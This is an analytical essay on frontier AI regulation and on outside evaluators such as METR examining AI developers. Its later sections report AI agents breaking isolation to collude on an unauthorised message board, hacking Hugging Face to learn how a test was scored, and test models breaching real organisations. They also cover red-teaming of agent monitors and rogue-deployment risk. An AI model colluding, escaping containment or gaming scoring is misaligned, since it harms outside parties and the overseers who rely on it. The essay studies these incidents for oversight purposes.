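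The legislature did not expect the law to replace developers' own care. It wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

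An earlier version of New York's AI safety bill would have banned a developer from releasing a model it judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The final text has no such ban. Its removal matters less than it seems, because a careless developer could have judged the risk reasonable.

New York's law improves on California's in some ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, though it defines such incidents in the same narrow way. It also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that closed Signature Bank in 2023. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement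 with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. This requirement falls short of a safety licence because the statement mainly identifies the company's owners and contacts, and the Act does not make filing depend on whether the company's models are safe.

The office can also write rules, and that power may matter more than the fines. California's statute sets most of the details, while a New York official who finds the quarterly summaries uninformative may be able to demand better ones.

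Illinois passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It copies much of the other two laws. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

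The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual compliance audits of large frontier developers. An auditor who checks only compliance may discover that a developer has ignored its framework, but she would be less likely to object to a weak framework that the developer follows. The Gujarat trial also suggests that her honesty will depend on who picks her, who pays her and whether anyone repeats her work.

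### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire one. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation must have enough technical experts and manage its conflicts of interest. The company it assesses may pay it, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

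That last rule would not have fixed the problem in Gujarat, where auditors depended on repeat business from the factories. A developer that can choose among recognised organisations will have the same influence over them unless the state checks their work. The state can withdraw recognition from an auditor that lacks integrity or competence, but SB 813 does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

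The law also states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft describes a state commission that would have published safety standards for auditors to apply. In the enacted version, the agency sets criteria for the auditors and consults working groups on standards. These groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, nevertheless called it a landmark in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. It may become a landmark if another law makes the audits compulsory.

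From January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, bans unregistered people from auditing compliance with state AI law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can therefore wait until the audit ends. Illinois's first audits will begin a year before the register of auditors has to exist.

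### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The developer must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

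Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. No American state has comparable powers over frontier models. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

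A developer with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. That equals the hypothetical fine in the earlier calculation, which could make the safety test worth running even without the threat of a lawsuit.

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

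Under the Code, a developer writes a safety framework and gives the Commission a report on each of its most capable models. It normally also has to bring in independent outside evaluators. It must report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

The Code also calls for signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions, giving risk staff enough independence, and using anonymous surveys to check whether employees feel able to raise concerns. This is an unusually direct attempt to produce a culture at AI developers through regulation, though it is easier to run a survey than to build a culture in which people speak up. The Code applies mainly to models that a company sells or plans to sell in Europe, so it is less clear how far it covers a model that a developer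 keeps for its own research.

### Promises to the White House

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no power to require licences or advance approval, MeriTalk reports. In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A developer would break no law by ignoring the accord or declining to share its model under the order.

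Public promises can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. Reuters reported in September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency did not need a new AI statute to open the inquiry. But it generally can't fine a company for a first deception, because it usually has to obtain an order first and can then fine the company for breaking it.

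Facebook's case shows how long enforcement can take. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required the company to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy controls every two years. PwC found the controls effective in a report covering 2015 to 2017, although by then Facebook knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, seven years after the settlement.

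### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model before releasing it or substantially changing a released version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

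If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The 1938 drug law had the same weakness. This default protects developers from an idle or hostile agency, but it makes safety depend on whether the NSA has enough staff to meet the deadline.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2026, relies more on private auditors. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments among the bill's requirements. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if nobody outside the company can use it. But "imminent" is a high bar, and a regulator may not act even when it expects harm. The FAA kept the 737 MAX flying after estimating that the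 unrepaired fleet would crash again.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal requirement for outside assessment.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

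The president could veto a tougher bill even if it passed both houses. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special panel on AI that might take jurisdiction from them. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties, but Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

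### Suing an AI developer

Private citizens cannot sue under the three state laws for a poor framework or a late incident report. But SB 53 (AGORA's text) and the RAISE Act (the New York State Senate's text) do not change existing legal rights, so an injured person can still bring an ordinary claim.

A victim who sues an AI developer for negligence has to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. She can also bring a product liability claim, arguing that the product had a defective design or lacked a proper warning, and she may not have to show that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot had exchanged messages with her 14-year-old son before he killed himself. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,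 so no higher court ruled on the case.

Families in cases like this usually have a record of what the chatbot wrote, but they still have to prove that those messages caused the harm. Proving causation would be harder in many of the disasters feared from frontier AI. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that disables a payment network for two days. The developer can argue that the criminal caused the damage, or that another company's model would have given the same help. Thousands of shops lose sales, but American courts often reject negligence claims for lost income when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged.

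If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers without instructions, there is no human criminal to blame. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. Crowell & Moring describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators.

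A revised European product liability directive will soon give victims more help. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect, or the defect's link to the harm, if the claimant shows it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules reduce the advantage a developer has from knowing how its model works, but they do not increase the assets available to pay for a catastrophe.

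The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around the problem that developers cannot pay damages that exceed their assets. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts would award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for the catastrophe in advance, while it still had money. This works only if similar, smaller accidents come first and courts can estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

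### Insurers

Insurers could act as another check on developers, but many want less exposure to AI. In January 2026 a body that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the minimum property damage that California counts as catastrophic.

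Insurers are used to large losses, but they prefer not to face many at once. If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could produce claims from all of them. A few specialist insurers test AI products before covering them, which could give the companies that use AI a reason to choose safer systems. This market mainly covers mistakes such as a chatbot's false answers, so it gives developers little reason to reduce catastrophic risks.

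### Who should check, and with what power

Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers can help developers but can't replace a government review, because the testers lack the capacity and security clearances. His argument is persuasive for weapons, since a tester who doesn't know the classified facts may not recognise a dangerous answer, but less so for a fault such as deceiving supervisors, where most of the relevant experts work outside government.

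Supporters of licensed private auditors want the state to set standards and let specialists compete to apply them. Auditors could pay market salaries and change their tests faster than an agency can change its rules. But competition helps only if auditors win business by being accurate. If developers choose their own auditors, the auditors may compete to be lenient, as the credit rating agencies did.

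The best argument for voluntary schemes is that nobody yet knows which rules work, so a poor standard written into law could force developers to spend money on the wrong tests for years. The major developers also published safety frameworks before any law required them. But California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail. A voluntary scheme also has the least effect on the developers that most need it, because they can decline to join.

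Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, doubts that testing will achieve much in any of these designs unless someone can act on the results. She said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Evidence from other industries supports her. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, and Silicon Valley Bank left 31 findings unresolved because nobody forced it to fix them in time.

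By that test, the European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier developers, if it is willing to use them. The three American states rely mainly on publicity and modest fines. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could stop a developer completely. But a regulator also needs something between a fine and a shutdown, such as the power to require a particular fix before the next release. The American AI Security Act comes closest to providing this.

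Bogen also co-wrote a paper that warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect large companies from competition because smaller ones can't afford to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have backed some form of outside assessment, which they could easily afford. Their support may still be sincere, since a careful company also gains if its rivals have to be careful. The worry seems weaker for the state laws, which place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It is stronger where engineers from the largest companies help to write the standards, because they may favour tests that only their own employers have the staff and computers to run.

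Exempting small companies can leave dangerous models outside the rules, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. A legislature could apply the same safety tests to every sufficiently capable model and fund small developers' tests with a levy on large ones. Small companies would still have to fix any problems found in testing.

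## What outside evaluators found inside AI companies

American law does not yet require AI developers to admit outside evaluators, and the European Commission has had the power to send them only since August. Most outsiders who have examined these companies were invited. The fullest record comes from METR, a non-profit that Anthropic compares to a bank examiner and that has reviewed Anthropic's risks repeatedly since 2025. Its work is good evidence of what skilled outsiders can find when a company cooperates, but much weaker evidence of what they would find at a company with something to hide.

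### Four levels of assurance

In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the whole company. At the fourth, they can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important.

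Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at level one. They recommend that level as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think levels three and four are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want developers to pilot them with outside researchers.

This is a problem for the third premise, that outside control works even where internal care is weak. A company that doesn't care about safety may be willing to mislead an auditor, and only a level-four audit could rule that out. A careless company may still be honest with its auditors. Silicon Valley Bank was badly run, but it handed over its records, and its examiners learned a great deal. But anyone who relies on a level-one audit has to trust that the company isn't misleading the auditor.

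Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. They also gave their own field's best work the lowest of the four grades, which makes that grade more credible.

### The first reviews

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. A risk report is a developer's written case, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptable. In the first one, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to take actions on their own that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what would be removed from the public version.

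The reviewers said they had assumed that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and that their methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

In March, METR (2026) published a review of a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had received one version dated 11 February and another on 3 March, and wrote a separate review of each. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. Anthropic seems to have rewritten part of its argument while outsiders were reading it, though the review may not have been the reason.

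METR reports that one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This kind of test depends much less on the company's word, because the evaluator can see directly whether an attack gets past the monitoring, and a successful attack gives engineers a specific fault to fix.

### A conclusion without enough evidence

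In May 2026 METR reviewed another of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had claimed there was very little risk that the model, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answering such questions often misjudge how much AI helps them. When summarising the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

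METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not do this work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of those fields. But METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

Unlike a drug regulator, METR could not refuse approval until the company provided better evidence, and the model was already in use. Some of the reassurance came from nothing having gone wrong since its release, which is a poor way to check a model that might cause a catastrophe.

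METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic prepared to the report, and expected the public version to follow. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

### Employee-level access

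On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI promised something similar.

The negotiations that followed were partly about who would control what the evaluators published. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, says both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared the findings could leak trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. For example, a new training method that makes a model much more capable would interest both competitors and anyone trying to judge the danger.

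A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as they went on. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

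Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. But it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a removal as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter most for judging safety culture, because they let staff describe, with no manager present, how managers treat objections. But an evaluator who works on site for months may become too deferential to the company, as some of the New York Fed's examiners did with the banks they supervised.

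Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report's most serious disclosure was that filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, but SecureBio cannot publish its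 conclusions about the chapter unless Anthropic agrees. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving the group more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR's most important findings so far came from a separate project, which began before Amodei's pledge and gave Anthropic much broader rights to redact. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI agents. They also interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times, on topics agreed beforehand that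 excluded the most sensitive ones.

In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was only 1.4. METR said this gap could be because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

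METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that by October AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps about 80%, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. A team whose members were really 12 times as productive might be expected to improve its models by more than a factor of two. Some of the gap may come from work that AI can't speed up, and some from people overestimating how much it helps them. METR found these answers hard to interpret, as it had the survey in the February report. It learned more from access to test scores and computing records than from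 asking people how productive they felt.

METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

That admission is a reason to treat the whole assessment with caution. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. They probably knew more about the question than anyone else at the company, but an evaluator who relies on insiders for data may share their blind spots. Anthropic also turned down a small number of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive. The project seems to fit level two of the scale better than level one, since METR saw a great deal of private data about the whole company, but it was far below level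 four.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

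Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

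His argument is reasonable, because if one laboratory discovers how to double its pace, the public is probably not safer when every laboratory knows how. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it would have had a commercial motive to keep the same material secret even if publishing it were harmless. An outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed.

METR thought the redactions were a serious drawback. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers could not weigh it themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

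This would matter less if AI evaluators had settled methods, as accountants do. An investor doesn't need to see every invoice because she knows roughly how an auditor should check them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. She wrote that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores on tests of its behaviour may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on those tests. She also argued that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to trust each other's opaque judgements.

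Companies have options between publishing everything and showing it only to METR. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a redacted one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), says that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the whole thing. McCandlish's argument about helping rivals has little force against a confidential reading by officials, if they can keep the contents secret. A second evaluator could also check METR's interpretation under the same confidentiality rules, as a small version of the back-checks in Gujarat.

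### The public report and the private one

On the same day, METR published a review of the automated research part of Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July. METR had seen both the public version and a private one, so it could compare them.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the total acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

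According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then.

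Anthropic's best guess was below two in both versions, so the public statement was not false, but it left out how close the guess was to two and how unsure the company was. Only someone with access to the private report could have discovered this, which makes it the clearest example so far of an outside evaluator learning something the public could not. The quarterly summaries that developers send to California could contain similar omissions, and the officials who read them have no private version to compare them with.

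Anthropic had begun to correct the record before METR published. Mowshowitz notes that in late September the company estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the document accompanying a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also promised that Anthropic would report on the speed of its progress, where it stood against its safety policy, and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

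### A pilot at four companies

We can infer little about other AI companies from one company's willingness to open its files. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The pilot examined the AI agents that these companies use internally and assessed the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents operate inside a company without its permission or control.

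The pilot was notable because METR could ask each of several fiercely competing companies about the same danger over the same four weeks. METR reported that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to METR's conclusions.

In the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The assessment's subject may explain much of the difference. A company loses little by publishing a general account of how it supervises its agents, but its methods for speeding up research are among its most valuable secrets. If so, redactions will be heaviest where the source of a company's commercial advantage also endangers everyone else.

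Companies took part by choice, and the pilot covered only four. A developer that expected embarrassing results could have stayed out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

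OpenAI published that report on 26 August, the same day that METR and another AI safety group, Redwood Research, published theirs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

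OpenAI had already traced the attack to its agents. METR added an independent account of how the agents had worked together and what they seemed to be after. It thought they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. A company can secure the answer key, but that may not help much if its agents will go to great lengths to learn what earns a high score.

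METR inferred the motive from what the agents did and wrote, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. METR also needed OpenAI's cooperation to see that reasoning, and could have done very little if OpenAI had refused. An air accident investigator, by contrast, has a legal right to the wreckage.

The outside evaluators arrived after the damage, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own test. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended. If the agents had been doing something society could not recover from, a careful report in August would have been no use.

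### When testing causes the harm

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations involving Irregular, an outside contractor. The incidents dated back to April, and malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had failures in tests connected to the live internet.

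These incidents suggest that evaluation carries risks of its own. To learn whether a model can break into a computer, testers have to let it try, and they may remove safeguards that apply to ordinary users. A sealed copy of a network protects outsiders, but it may be too simple to show what the model can do, or the model may detect that it is in a test. A live connection makes the test more realistic, but a mistake in the setup can then harm people outside it.

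The Anthropic case also shows how two organisations can fail together. The contractor and the developer both had reason to confirm that the tests could reach only their intended targets. Yet Anthropic did not disclose the earliest incident until more than three months after it. An outside tester adds little protection if each side assumes the other has checked the settings.

Anthropic responded by halting external cybersecurity evaluations, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The halt was sensible if the tests were unsafe, but while it lasted, outsiders could not check the models' hacking abilities in the same way. Laws that require outside testing will also need rules for the testers, such as requiring them to prove that a test environment is isolated before they run a model in it.

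### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets this standard. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although its *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR used most of the free tokens in the November project to analyse data. But it depends on companies for access and could not do this kind of work without it.

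Anthropic plans to have Faculty, the AI business of the large consulting firm Accenture, evaluate its models, try to make them misbehave and assess whether they act as intended. But Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's Claude models, so its sales could suffer if Faculty found them unsafe. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

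Accenture's size does not guarantee its independence from Anthropic. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the people at the audit firm who dealt with Enron still cared about the account. Anthropic says its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, so there is still time to put Faculty's evaluators under managers who gain nothing from sales of Claude.

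Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. In Gujarat, auditors who depended on polluters for repeat business reported results far more favourable than the truth. METR's record at Anthropic has been better than that comparison suggests. It publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access, which speaks well of both organisations. No rule would have stopped a less confident company from hiring someone else.

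OpenAI's promised assessors will face the same problem, and OpenAI was among the companies that sought control over publication. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an official body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects accounting firms. Under these rules, a company could still choose its evaluator but would gain less from choosing a weak one.

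### Whether findings changed decisions

The reviews in March and May appear to have led Anthropic to revise its risk reports. Better reports are useful because a company that has to defend its reasoning to a critical reader may notice that it is poor. But both times METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, so Anthropic had no reason to stop using the model.

The summer's larger changes followed incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, eight days before METR published its findings on Hugging Face. METR may have shared some of those findings privately by then, but a break-in at another company was reason enough to pause.

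There is no public case in which a METR finding clearly made a company delay a release or stop training a model. Companies don't usually explain what they would have done otherwise, so an evaluator's private warning could have had an effect that outsiders haven't heard about. METR also may not yet have found anything alarming enough to test whether a company would do so. The closest case is METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic responded by promising further analysis and new safety measures.

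Publicity gives METR some influence. A company that wants customers, staff and investors to think it careful won't want METR to say publicly that its report understated the pace of its research, but a company that doesn't mind can ignore the criticism or decline to invite METR back. If METR had concluded in October that Anthropic should stop training its next model, the terms of the project would have let METR publish that conclusion, but Anthropic could have continued training.

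## Whether evaluators can keep pace and trust their tests

Even if a government gave METR the power to stop a company from releasing a model, METR would still need time to examine the model, people to do the work, and tests that measured the danger. The fourth premise, that the conditions that keep other industries safe also hold for frontier AI, requires that evaluators can get all three.

### Ten working days

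OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days later. By 27 November both companies had released newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

Before Opus 5.5 came out, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to it and ran five tasks. That much time is barely enough for one standard measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a measurement involves about 1,000 test runs, which should take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious successes by hand.

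Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found Opus 5.5 moderately better than an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, and thought it was unlikely to automate AI research completely. METR did not try to assess whether the model was aligned. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

Other evaluators get less time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to test the biological abilities of GPT-6 Astra in five business days and received four. It had to narrow the assessment. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. An evaluation of 20 business days that began on the day of Astra's release would have been unfinished when Opus 5.5 came out.

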